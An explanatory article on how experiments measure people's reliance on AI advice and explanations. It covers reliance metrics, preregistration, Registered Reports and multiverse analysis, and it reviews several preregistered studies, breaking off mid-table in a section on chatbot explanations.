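# Preregistration and Reproducibility in Experiments on Explanations and Reliance on AI Advice

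## What does an experiment on reliance and explanations measure?

AI systems now advise people on decisions they still make themselves, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an applicant should get a loan. Some of the advice is wrong, so people do best when they follow the right advice and reject the rest. Experiments on whether people do this surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Most of them run online with paid participants. They test when people follow AI advice and whether an explanation helps them reject wrong advice. An explanation here means anything shown with the advice to say why the system gave it, such as highlighted words, similar past cases or a written rationale. How far anyone should believe the results depends first on what the researchers measured, and then on how they planned and analysed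 the experiment and whether others could repeat it.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked participants to decide whether to lend money to a series of loan applicants. Each trial showed six facts about the loan application, including the borrower's monthly income, credit score and interest rate, and the AI's recommendation on whether to lend. One group saw only this information. Another group also saw the financial return that the model predicted for each choice, and a third saw how much each of the six facts mattered to the model overall.

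In this pilot study, 121 participants recruited through Prolific each judged 12 loan applications. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI's recommendation was right on eight and wrong on four. A recommendation counted as right if it was the option with the better estimated return, since nobody can observe what a refused loan would have earned. Only the four applications with wrong recommendations tested whether a participant caught the AI's errors.

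### Answering once or twice

The loan experiment used a concurrent design, in which participants see the advice together with the task and answer once. If a participant lends to an applicant the AI favoured, the data look the same whether the advice changed their decision or they would have lent anyway.

In a sequential design, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. This design was first used in research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system and the participant is the judge. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied it to hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half of them fakes written by crowd workers. Participants called each review genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. For one group, the words that had influenced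 the AI's verdict were also highlighted. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) adds a check before the final answer, in which participants must pick out the features that the AI's written explanation mentioned. This check ensures that people read the explanation, but it may also make them read it more closely than they would outside an experiment.

Researchers can use the first answer to see who changed their mind and in which direction. They can also compare the outcome with a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes, which is the best result that combining the person's own prediction with the AI's could have achieved.

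But the design may itself change behaviour. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. The procedure changed both timing and selection, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Selection alone is a common shortcut. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants received advice only when it differed from their first answer, because in a pre-study none of ten students had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Participants knew this rule, so when they received no advice, they could infer that it matched their answer.

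### The measures, worked through for one participant

Reliance is the observed behaviour of using AI advice in a decision. A hypothetical participant in a sequential two-choice task of 20 trials illustrates how measures of reliance differ.

The advice is right on 15 trials. The participant starts wrong on six of these and switches to the advice on four of the six. On the other nine, they start right and stay right. The advice is wrong on the remaining five trials. The participant starts right on three of these and keeps the right answer on two of the three. On the other two, they start wrong and stay wrong. Because the task has only two choices, their initial answer on those two trials already agrees with the advice.

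| Measure | Formula | This participant | Design needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice / all trials | 16/20 = 80% | either |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice / trials where the first answer differed from it | 5/9 = 56% | sequential |
| Overreliance | final answers that match wrong advice / trials with wrong advice | 3/5 = 60% | either |
| Underreliance | final answers that depart from right advice / trials with right advice | 2/15 = 13% | either |
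| Relative AI reliance | answers corrected after right advice / trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | 4/6 = 67% | sequential |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept / trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 2/3 = 67% | sequential |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | 0 or 1 on each trial | sequential |

The agreement and switch fractions measure deference, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. This participant's final answers agree with the AI's on 80% of trials, but they already agreed on 55% before the participant saw any advice.

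Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If someone first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45, they have moved 5 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. In a two-choice task, it is 1 if the person switches to the advice and 0 if they stay with their first choice, so its average is the switch fraction.

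Overreliance needs the most care. The participant ends up with the AI's wrong answer on three trials of five, yet only one of those three errors came from switching to the advice. They would have made the other two without any AI. In a two-choice task where people who start out in agreement with the advice stay there, the measures are connected as follows, with *w* for the share of wrong-advice trials on which the person starts wrong:

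overreliance = *w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − relative self-reliance)

Here that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. If the items had been easier and the person had started wrong on only a tenth of them, the same response to advice would have produced an overreliance of 40%. Two experiments can therefore report very different overreliance because one used harder questions. In a concurrent design, researchers can partly correct for this with a control group that works without advice. The control group's error rate on the same items estimates *w*, and the amount by which overreliance exceeds that rate estimates the advice's average effect, though not its effect on any one person.

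Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for this reason. Both measures exclude every trial on which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell on those trials whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This leaves fewer trials to analyze. Relative self-reliance for the participant above is calculated from three trials, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

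How researchers average also matters when counts are small. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give an example with two people. One starts wrong once and ignores the right advice. The other starts wrong once and takes it. Relative AI reliance is 1/2. If the second person instead starts wrong twice and takes the advice both times, pooling all the trials gives 2/3, while averaging the two people's scores still gives 1/2. Pooling gives more weight to people who are bad at the task. But a person who never disagrees with the AI at first has a score of 0/0, which can't be averaged. Casolin and colleagues entered 50% in such cases. That convention is defensible, but it pulls the average towards the middle. Relative self-reliance in their four groups averaged between 73% and 89%, so each 50% they entered would have lowered it.

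### Why one number is not enough

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition of appropriate reliance. A common definition is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. A stricter one also requires that they do so because they can tell right advice from wrong.

In a two-choice task, a pooled score on the common definition equals final accuracy. The invented participant ends with 15 right answers out of 20, up from 12 before the advice. Someone who copied every recommendation without reading the question would also get 15, with an overreliance of 100%. The rate of following advice isn't very informative either. Jakubik and colleagues point out that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could range from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations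 they follow.

Pooling trials with right and wrong advice can hide how explanations affect each kind. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) predicted that written explanations would increase appropriate reliance, and it rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode the AI 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). Explanations did not detectably help participants catch errors, though the interval is consistent with modest help or modest harm. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

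Reporting two numbers avoids this if both are precise enough. The hotel-review experiment had 200 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded, and each judged 16 reviews. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was wrong on eight of the 16. They had hypothesised that explanations would raise relative AI reliance, which went from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = .05). They had also predicted an effect on relative self-reliance, without specifying a direction, and it went from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = .54).

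Schemmer and colleagues infer that people did not simply follow the AI more, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. This inference seems too strong. Their reported t-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0 to 19 points for the gain and roughly -10 to +5 points for the change in self-reliance. An explanation that made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right, would also fit these data. Neither group reached appropriate reliance as the article defines it, which requires the person with the AI to be more accurate than either alone.

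### Trust is an attitude

The same participants rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so trust hardly changed even though relative AI reliance rose by nine points.

Trust is a belief or feeling about the adviser that people report in questionnaires. It often goes together with reliance, but each can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still thinks the adviser's recommendation is the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and belief correlated at .425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.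 *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A finding that explanations raise trust is therefore weak evidence about what people will do with wrong advice.

### What researchers actually report

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments selected from 729 search results. They kept only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance, and dropped those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so experiments in the wider field presumably measure reliance less carefully than those in their sample. Twenty of the studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both.

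They found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, with its two relative measures. The other two take a dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. Casolin and colleagues describe this view as comparing the odds of helpful and harmful outcomes. The three views differ on trials like the two where the invented participant started wrong, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong. The traditional view classes these as overreliance, the appropriateness view leaves them out, and the dominance view has a separate category for them, "detrimental reliance".

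Raees and Papangelis conclude in their review that there is no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. The most common measure is final accuracy, which 16 studies report. Thirteen studies report overreliance, ten report relative AI reliance, nine report relative self-reliance and eight report underreliance. Eight report the agreement fraction, and seven or eight report the switch fraction (the review's table lists seven, its text eight). One reports weight of advice.

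Their table of what each study measured suggests a worse problem than the lack of agreed names. Only two of the 22 studies list both overreliance and relative AI reliance, so the literature is split into two groups whose main results can't be compared directly. Five studies list overreliance without underreliance, and on that measure alone, an explanation that merely made people follow the AI less often would look like a success.

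Papers can use the same name for different quantities. The review's appendix defines overreliance as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of trials with initial disagreement. The participant above scores 1/9, or 11%, by that formula and 60% by the usual one. The appendix also inverts the fraction for weight of advice, which would turn a weight of 0.25 into 4. Readers comparing overreliance across papers need to check the formula each time, and ideally the counts behind it.

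### Planning, recomputing and repeating

Because so many measures are available, researchers could try several and report the one that gave the best result. Preregistration is meant to limit this. It is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, design and planned analysis that researchers make before they see the data. It lets readers distinguish confirmatory analyses, which researchers fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which they chose after seeing the data. Casolin and colleagues, for instance, describe their analysis as exploratory and post hoc.

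A computational reproduction tries to obtain the reported results again from the original data, without new participants. For the hotel reviews, this would mean recalculating the 29.6% and 38.9% from the recorded answers of 199 people. A successful reproduction shows that the numbers follow from the data, but it doesn't show whether the effect is real.

A direct replication collects new data with the original procedure and materials. New participants would judge the same reviews, with the same advice and highlighted words. If the gain in relative AI reliance was due to chance in who took part, it should shrink or vanish.

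A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task, explanation or population, for example with loan applications instead of reviews, or a written rationale instead of highlighted words. Success would show that the claim holds more widely. Failure is harder to interpret, because the original finding may have been wrong or the change may have affected the result.

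## What does preregistration fix, and what does it leave open?

Researchers can analyse one reliance experiment in many defensible ways, and the answers can differ. Suppose they want to know whether explanations lower overreliance, and they have run a sequential experiment with two groups, one of which saw explanations. They still have to choose:

- the outcome measure, such as overreliance, the agreement fraction or final accuracy
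- whether to count all trials or only those on which the person's first answer differed from the advice
- which participants to exclude
- whether to average each participant's trials and compare the averages, or to fit a mixed-effects model, which analyses every trial and allows for differences between people and between items
- whether practice trials count
- when to stop recruiting.

A routine choice like the exclusion rule can create an apparent effect. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in each group copy every recommendation without reading, and the other 90 have an average overreliance of 50%. Each group's overreliance is then 55%. If the researchers exclude people who fail a question about the explanation, only the explanation group loses its copiers. Its measured overreliance falls to 50% while the other group's stays at 55%, even if the explanation did nothing.

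### Twenty-four analyses of one experiment

Three outcome measures, two exclusion rules, two sets of trials and two statistical models give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses of the same data. The choice about practice trials doubles this to 48.

If explanations have no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 24 independent tests, it is about 71%.

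The 24 analyses are not independent, though, because they use the same people and many of the same trials. If the explanation group happens to contain unusually careful people, several analyses will be significant together. The false positives are then concentrated in fewer experiments, so the chance that an experiment has at least one is lower than 71%. How much lower depends on how strongly the analyses correlate.

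The effect of the stopping rule on false positives is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers test after half the participants, stop if the result is significant, and otherwise recruit the other half and test everyone. They would get a false positive about 8.3% of the time. The rate would be 9.8% if the two tests were independent, but the second test reuses the data from the first.

An honest researcher who tries a few analyses and keeps the one that seems most sensible may not notice that the results influenced their judgement. They may also come to believe they had expected the result all along. In *HARK no more*, Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix (2018) argued that preregistration would protect experiments in human-computer interaction (HCI) from this second problem, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). The protection depends on how much the preregistered plan specifies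 and whether anyone compares it with the published article.

### What a plan should contain

*Apéritif* (Pang, Reinecke and Just, 2022) collects recommendations from earlier literature on what researchers should preregister, including their hypotheses, how they will measure each variable, the design, the statistical model, the sample size and the reason for it, and the exclusion rules. Ideally, they also upload their analysis code. The table below applies this advice to a hypothetical experiment on spotting fake reviews.

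| Line of the plan | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Existing data | None. |
| Hypothesis | Highlighted words lower overreliance, compared with advice alone. |
| Design | Sequential, two answers to choose from. Random assignment to advice alone or advice with highlighted words. Everyone judges the same 24 reviews, and the advice is wrong on 8. |
| Primary outcome | For each participant, final answers that match wrong advice, divided by the wrong-advice trials they answered. |
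| Trials | All wrong-advice trials, whatever the first answer. The 4 practice trials do not count. |
| Sample size | 320 people, 160 per group. If 10% fail the checks, 144 per group remain. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends at 320. Nobody examines the outcomes before then. |
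| Exclusions | Anyone who fails two attention checks, both placed before the first advice. |
| Missing data | People who quit early stay in if they answered at least one wrong-advice trial. Dropout reported for each group. |
| Test | Welch's t-test on participants' scores, two-sided, at the 5% level, with a 95% interval for the difference. |
| Second outcome | Underreliance, with its 95% interval. Claim better detection of errors only if overreliance falls and this interval rules out a rise in underreliance of 5 points or more. |
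| Exploratory | Everything else, including trust ratings and subgroups. |

The attention checks come before the advice so that the explanation can't affect who fails them. The second outcome would show a general drop in reliance.

The line on trials matters because counting only initial disagreements, the trials on which a person can switch, could make the comparison between groups unfair. Someone who has seen highlighted words on ten reviews may have learned what to look for, and may then give better first answers on the eleventh. The two groups would then initially disagree with the AI on different reviews. Counting every wrong-advice trial avoids this problem, but the result mixes the effect on first answers with the effect on switching.

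A good way to check a plan is to ask whether two analysts with only the plan and the data would get the same number. They should with the entry above, but a plan that says only "we will test whether explanations reduce overreliance" would let them choose among most of the analyses described earlier.

### A form, a full plan and a Registered Report

Most HCI researchers who preregister use one of two public websites, AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF). AsPredicted has a nine-question form and turns the answers into a short, time-stamped document. The standard OSF template is longer and splits the same material into more fields. In a Registered Report, by contrast, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone collects data.

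| | AsPredicted form | OSF standard template | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | one question on the number or what will determine it | separate fields for the number, the reason and the stopping rule | reviewers assess it and can ask for more |
| Missing data | no question | its own field | reviewers can ask for a rule |
| Outside check before data collection | none | none | editor and peer reviewers |
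| Later changes | authors decide, and should disclose them | authors decide, and should disclose them | minor ones only, with the editor's approval |
| Decision to publish | after the results | after the results | before the results |

The AsPredicted form has enough room for the model entry above, but it doesn't prompt researchers for every line, so a busy team is more likely to leave something out. Exact answers still matter more than the length of the form.

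In a Registered Report, authors first submit a Stage 1 manuscript with their theory, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal accepts it in principle. The Stage 2 manuscript adds the results and any exploratory analyses. The journal publishes it whatever the results, provided the authors followed the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* dates the format to 2013, when the journal *Cortex* introduced it. Houck, Chin and colleagues (2022) report in *Registered reports in forensic science* that more than 300 journals accept it.

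Reviewers who see a plan before data collection can still improve the experiment, rather than only criticise it. In a reliance study, they could point out that three wrong-advice trials per person are too few, or that an attention check applies to only one group. Houck and colleagues suggest that early review explains why *PLOS Biology* accepted 88% of its Registered Reports, most after substantial revisions, compared with 50% of its regular submissions.

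### Do Registered Reports produce different results?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports (95% interval roughly 33% to 55%) and 96% of the ordinary articles (roughly 92% to 98%), so chance can't explain the gap.

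Part of it could come from what people choose to study. Researchers may pick this format when they doubt an effect, because they know the journal will publish a negative result. Early supporters also wanted the format to encourage replications. *Registered Reports*, an early article on the format, presents it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives to repeat studies or report negative results. If researchers used it to retest doubtful findings, they would get many negative results even if they analysed their data no more honestly than other researchers.

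The choice of hypotheses could explain the low rate of positive results in Registered Reports, but it can't easily explain the high rate in ordinary articles. Suppose half the hypotheses in Registered Reports are true, and the studies get a positive result for 90% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. Then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5% of the hypotheses would have positive results, which is close to the observed 44%. In ordinary articles, even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need to detect true effects 96% of the time to match the observed rate, and few fields run experiments that large. Selective publication, flexible analysis or both probably account for much of the 96%.

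Parapsychology allows a comparison with less uncertainty about which hypotheses are true. A separate article, also called *Registered reports*, examined 25 Registered Reports and 35 other papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, the supposed ability to move things with the mind. If neither exists, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. In the Registered Reports, 11 of 131 tests were significant, or 8.4% (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%). In the other papers, 66 of 232 were, or 28.4% (21.5% to 36.4%). The difference between the two topics did not explain the gap. Authors chose their own format, so the more careful ones may have preferred Registered Reports, but a rate of 28% is hard to explain without some selection of results.

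In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. These ratings are opinions and don't show that the results would replicate.

Ordinary preregistration should not be credited with the whole difference. It limits flexible analysis, but journal editors still see the results before deciding whether to publish. Pang and colleagues cite evidence from clinical trials that the share of studies with a significant main result fell from 57% to 8% with preregistration. But in their own search of HCI papers, they found 32 preregistered studies that used significance tests, and only two of those reported non-significant findings. They did not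 record the result for each paper's first hypothesis, so this count is not directly comparable with the 96% in psychology. It does suggest that negative results remain rare even in preregistered HCI papers.

### How common is preregistration in the field?

Cockburn and colleagues expected preregistration to grow substantially in HCI, and it has grown from almost nothing. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, randomly sampled empirical papers from CHI, the field's main conference. None of the 118 papers from 2017 had a preregistration, and seven of the 127 from 2022 did (5.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 11%). Pang and colleagues searched all 2,874 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences and found 32 (1.1%) with a preregistration that readers could open. Six more papers linked to pages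 that were empty or no longer existed.

These percentages make the field look worse than it is, because many HCI papers test no hypothesis. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues classed 27 of the 127 papers from 2022 that they examined as confirmatory. But even if all seven preregistered papers were among those 27, the other 20 tested hypotheses without a public plan. For comparison, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 201 of 2,006 sports science articles (10.0%) were preregistered.

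The counts also cover HCI as a whole and end in 2022. Researchers who study reliance often borrow their methods from psychology, so they may preregister more than other HCI researchers do. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found no HCI journal that offered Registered Reports in January 2023.

The rates are probably low partly because researchers are unfamiliar with preregistration. In interviews for *Embracing Transparency* (2024), a second-year PhD student in HCI thought that someone had to approve the method before data collection could start, which is true only of Registered Reports. Another participant believed that researchers can't change their method after preregistering. One had preregistered a study because her collaborators, who were psychologists, asked for it.

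### Do researchers follow their plans?

The 32 papers that Pang and colleagues found contained 47 preregistrations, since some papers reported several studies. The team checked whether each part of a plan was clear enough for someone else to follow. The research questions were clear enough in 36 of the 43 plans that stated them, but the analysis was clear enough in only 25 of the 43 that described one, and the design in only 18 of the 40 that described one. One plan listed user perception as a variable but didn't say how to measure it. Another set a target of 40 to 60 participants without explaining the range or giving an exclusion rule. In four papers, the authors used preregistration documents they had designed themselves. None of these documents had a time stamp, so readers can't tell whether the authors wrote them before seeing the data.

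The team then compared the plans with the papers and found differences in 45 of the 47 plans and 31 of the 32 papers. Only three of those 31 papers disclosed all the differences. The article is less clear about which parts of the plans changed. According to its text, 18 of 43 analysis plans were inconsistent with the paper, but its chart appears to show the same 18 as consistent, so either 18 or 25 differed.

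Some differences between plan and paper mattered much more than others. One team planned 30 trials per participant and ran between 31 and 40, which probably did little harm. Another planned to recruit 120 people and reported 50. A third structured its paper around five hypotheses that weren't in the plan, and a fourth described an analysis as preregistered when it wasn't. Preregistration is supposed to prevent the last two, and readers would notice them only by opening the plan.

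Psychology does not seem to do much better. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. All 27 deviated from their plans, and only one explained the deviation.

Deviating from the plan is often reasonable, because researchers run into problems they didn't foresee. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat published experiments from protocols that reviewers had approved. Once the laboratory work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes. Online experiments are simpler, but a recommendation may display wrongly on some phones, or far more people than expected may fail a check. Readers need a list of the changes, with the reason for each and whether the researchers made it before or after they saw the results.

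A plan can also cover only part of an article. The preregistration for one experiment on how stakes affect reliance covered only the performance metrics. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024), written by two psychology students, describes a team, including leading advocates of preregistration, that argued that rigorous methods make findings more replicable. The team had preregistered how to analyse each replication, but the students could find no preregistration for the main claim. Readers who see "preregistered" in an abstract still have to check which results it applies to.

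Counts of deviations don't include preregistered plans that readers never see. In a survey by Pang and colleagues, one researcher left the preregistration link out of a submission because they had changed the study after preregistering it. Researchers can also file several plans and cite the one that fits their results. They can even file a plan after the experiment is over, since a time stamp shows when they filed it but not what they already knew.

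### Objections and replies

One objection to preregistration is that vague plans make papers look more rigorous than they are. The evidence above supports this, and the remedy is more specific plans. Pang and colleagues built a browser extension for the AsPredicted form that asks for each variable, its type and the test that connects them, and then generates the analysis code. They tried it with 17 HCI researchers and found that it reduced the effort of preregistering. Researchers can get much of the benefit without a tool if they write their analysis code early and run it on made-up data, because they then have to decide what to do with a participant who never disagreed with the AI.

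A planned test can also turn out to be a poor choice. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues preregistered a z-test for proportions to compare the two years, but several proportions were close to zero or one, where that test is unreliable. They switched to a method that handles extreme proportions and disclosed the change, which was better than following the plan. When the planned test is usable but inferior, researchers can report both tests so that readers see whether the choice affected the conclusion.

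A deeper objection is that preregistration does not improve a weak experiment. According to Spiegeloog, the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks that clear descriptions of methods, larger effects and better measurement matter more. Brian Nosek, a leader of the replication movement, agreed with his suggestions but replied that some of them only work with a more robust foundation of evidence. Gelman's point applies strongly to reliance research. A measure based on three wrong-advice trials per person is very noisy even when it is perfectly preregistered, and a study that follows its plan exactly can still produce a chance result. The studies that linked thinking about God to accepting AI advice were preregistered but failed to replicate.

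Preregistration allows unplanned analyses as long as researchers label them. Others worry that it still discourages exploration, which matters in HCI because researchers often revise a system after watching people use it, and many useful ideas come from patterns that nobody predicted. Suppose a team finds, after looking at the data, that explanations helped only the participants who were slow to answer. They can report this as exploratory and then preregister a second experiment to test it. The second experiment needs new participants, because the data that suggested the idea can't also be used to test it.

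### Running all the reasonable analyses

When researchers preregister a study, they choose one analysis in advance. This doesn't show whether the finding would hold under other reasonable analyses of the same data, which Errington and colleagues call robustness. Researchers can test robustness directly with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report the spread of results.

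The first step with the 24 analyses above is to separate those that test different claims. Final accuracy and the agreement fraction measure different things from overreliance, so a disagreement between these outcomes is little evidence about robustness. Keeping only overreliance leaves eight analyses, which combine two exclusion rules, two sets of trials and two models. Suppose the estimated effect of explanations in these eight ranges from a fall of 2 points to a fall of 9, and the 95% interval excludes zero in three of them. The direction is then consistent, but the evidence is weaker than it would seem from a paper that reported only the 9-point fall.

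Some of that spread follows from the formula that links overreliance to relative self-reliance, because relative self-reliance counts only trials where people initially disagree with the advice. Suppose people start wrong on 40% of wrong-advice trials, and explanations don't change that. A 10-point fall in overreliance among the initial disagreements is then a fall of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points over all wrong-advice trials, so the two results are consistent. A multiverse report should therefore show the two sets of trials separately instead of treating the difference as a sign that the result is fragile.

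Researchers also can't count the eight results as eight independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same people. To test the results together, researchers can randomly shuffle which participants are labeled as having received explanations, rerun all eight analyses, and repeat this thousands of times. If, say, 12% of the shuffles produce three or more significant results, then getting three out of eight would not be very surprising even if explanations had no effect.

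Researchers must decide which analyses are reasonable enough to include in a multiverse, and they could fill it with near-copies of a favourable one. Preregistering the list of analyses prevents this, and it also means they don't have to rely on a single model. For the review experiment, they could name Welch's t-test on all wrong-advice trials as the main test and commit to reporting the other seven analyses alongside it.

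## How have preregistered experiments on explanations been designed, and what did they find?

Designers of AI tools hoped that people who could see how a model works would notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how a transparent model calculated its price from the apartment's features, while others saw only the price from an opaque model. The models made the same predictions.

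People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were less able to spot and correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

Later preregistered experiments used explanations that are easier to read, such as shaded words or a paragraph of reasons. These explanations still did little to help people catch errors, though the evidence for this is much stronger in some experiments than in others.

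### Heatmaps and charts in a hiring task

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, asked participants to play a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared two-page résumés with a list of criteria and called each applicant suitable or unsuitable. After two practice résumés with feedback, they judged 16 more, half of them from suitable applicants. A control group worked without advice. Everyone else saw a recommendation with each résumé, and 12 of the 16 recommendations were right. The researchers chose at random which résumés got wrong advice, so those résumés were not unusually hard to judge.

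Five experiments used this task, with 1,403 participants in total. Experiments 1a and 1b had no explanations and tested whether it mattered if the advice seemed to come from a colleague or an AI. In the other three, all advice came from an AI, and about half the people who received it also saw an explanation. Experiments 2a and 2b used heatmaps, which shaded the words in the résumé that mattered most to the system. Experiment 2c used a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. If the AI rejected an applicant whose bars were all green, that was an obvious sign of an error.

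The table shows how much wrong advice hurt. The intervals are approximate because they treat each person's decisions as independent.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong decisions, no advice | Wrong decisions, wrong advice | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 370 students | 31.8% | 42.4% | 10.6 points (7 to 14) |
| 1b | 242 human resources employees | 31.8% | 44.1% | 12.3 points (8 to 17) |
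| 2a | 328 students | 29.4% | 38.9% | 9.5 points (6 to 13) |
| 2b | 143 students | 27.3% | 37.9% | 10.6 points (5 to 16) |
| 2c | 320 students | 28.0% | 37.0% | 9.1 points (5 to 13) |

With only two possible answers, a wrong decision after wrong advice always matches the advice, so the fourth column shows overreliance. About three quarters of these mistakes would have happened without the advice, because the control group made that many on its own. The advice added 9 to 12 points. This increase is the best-supported result in the article, since it appeared in all five experiments and was no smaller among people who work in human resources.

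Correct advice reduced errors by only 3 to 8 percentage points. It was three times as common as wrong advice, so in most of the experiments people with advice were slightly more accurate overall than people without it. But no group reached the 75% accuracy that a person could have achieved by copying every recommendation.

Cecil and colleagues had hypothesised that explanations would improve decisions. Their regression estimates the effect of explanations on people who received wrong advice as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect and a higher number means that explanations made the right decision more likely. The reported standard errors imply these intervals:

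- heatmaps with 60 seconds per résumé (2a): 1.26 (0.94 to 1.68)
- heatmaps with no time limit (2b): 0.75 (0.48 to 1.17)
- bar charts (2c): 1.07 (0.78 to 1.46).

None of the three effects is statistically significant, and they differ in direction. Their precision-weighted average is 1.08 (0.89 to 1.31). If people reject 60% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, this interval corresponds to rejecting roughly 57% to 66% with one. The article's title is a little too strong, because the data rule out a large benefit from these explanations but not a modest one.

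When the advice was wrong, people who saw bar charts were more confident in their decisions by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale (0.09 to 0.59), although they were no more accurate. The researchers had not expected this and tested several outcomes, so the effect needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it. An effect from experiment 1a shows why a second test matters. Students there handled wrong advice better when it seemed to come from a colleague (odds ratio 1.35), but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes and experience, and it was smaller and not significant in experiment 1b.

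The preregistrations, data and analysis scripts are public on the OSF. The researchers did not register experiments 1b and 2b separately because they regarded them as replications of 1a and 2a. That is reasonable for the analysis, which stayed the same, but it meant that the sample size of 2b was not preregistered. According to a power analysis for the first two experiments, each condition needed at least 60 people. Experiment 2b had 95 people across its two advice conditions, or about 48 in each, and its estimate is the least precise of the three.

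The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the experiment varied. This rule is also hard to assess because the article doesn't report how many people each group lost. The checks may have removed careless people from one group more than from another.

### Reasons and sources in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot usually gives reasons to support its answer, but they may not describe how the model arrived at it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They seemed to judge an answer by its explanation, any contradictions in the explanation, and its sources. The researchers then preregistered an experiment on these three features with new participants.

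Each of the 308 participants in the analysis answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanatory paragraph, and came with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so they saw four wrong answers, only one of which had an explanation and no sources.

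| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
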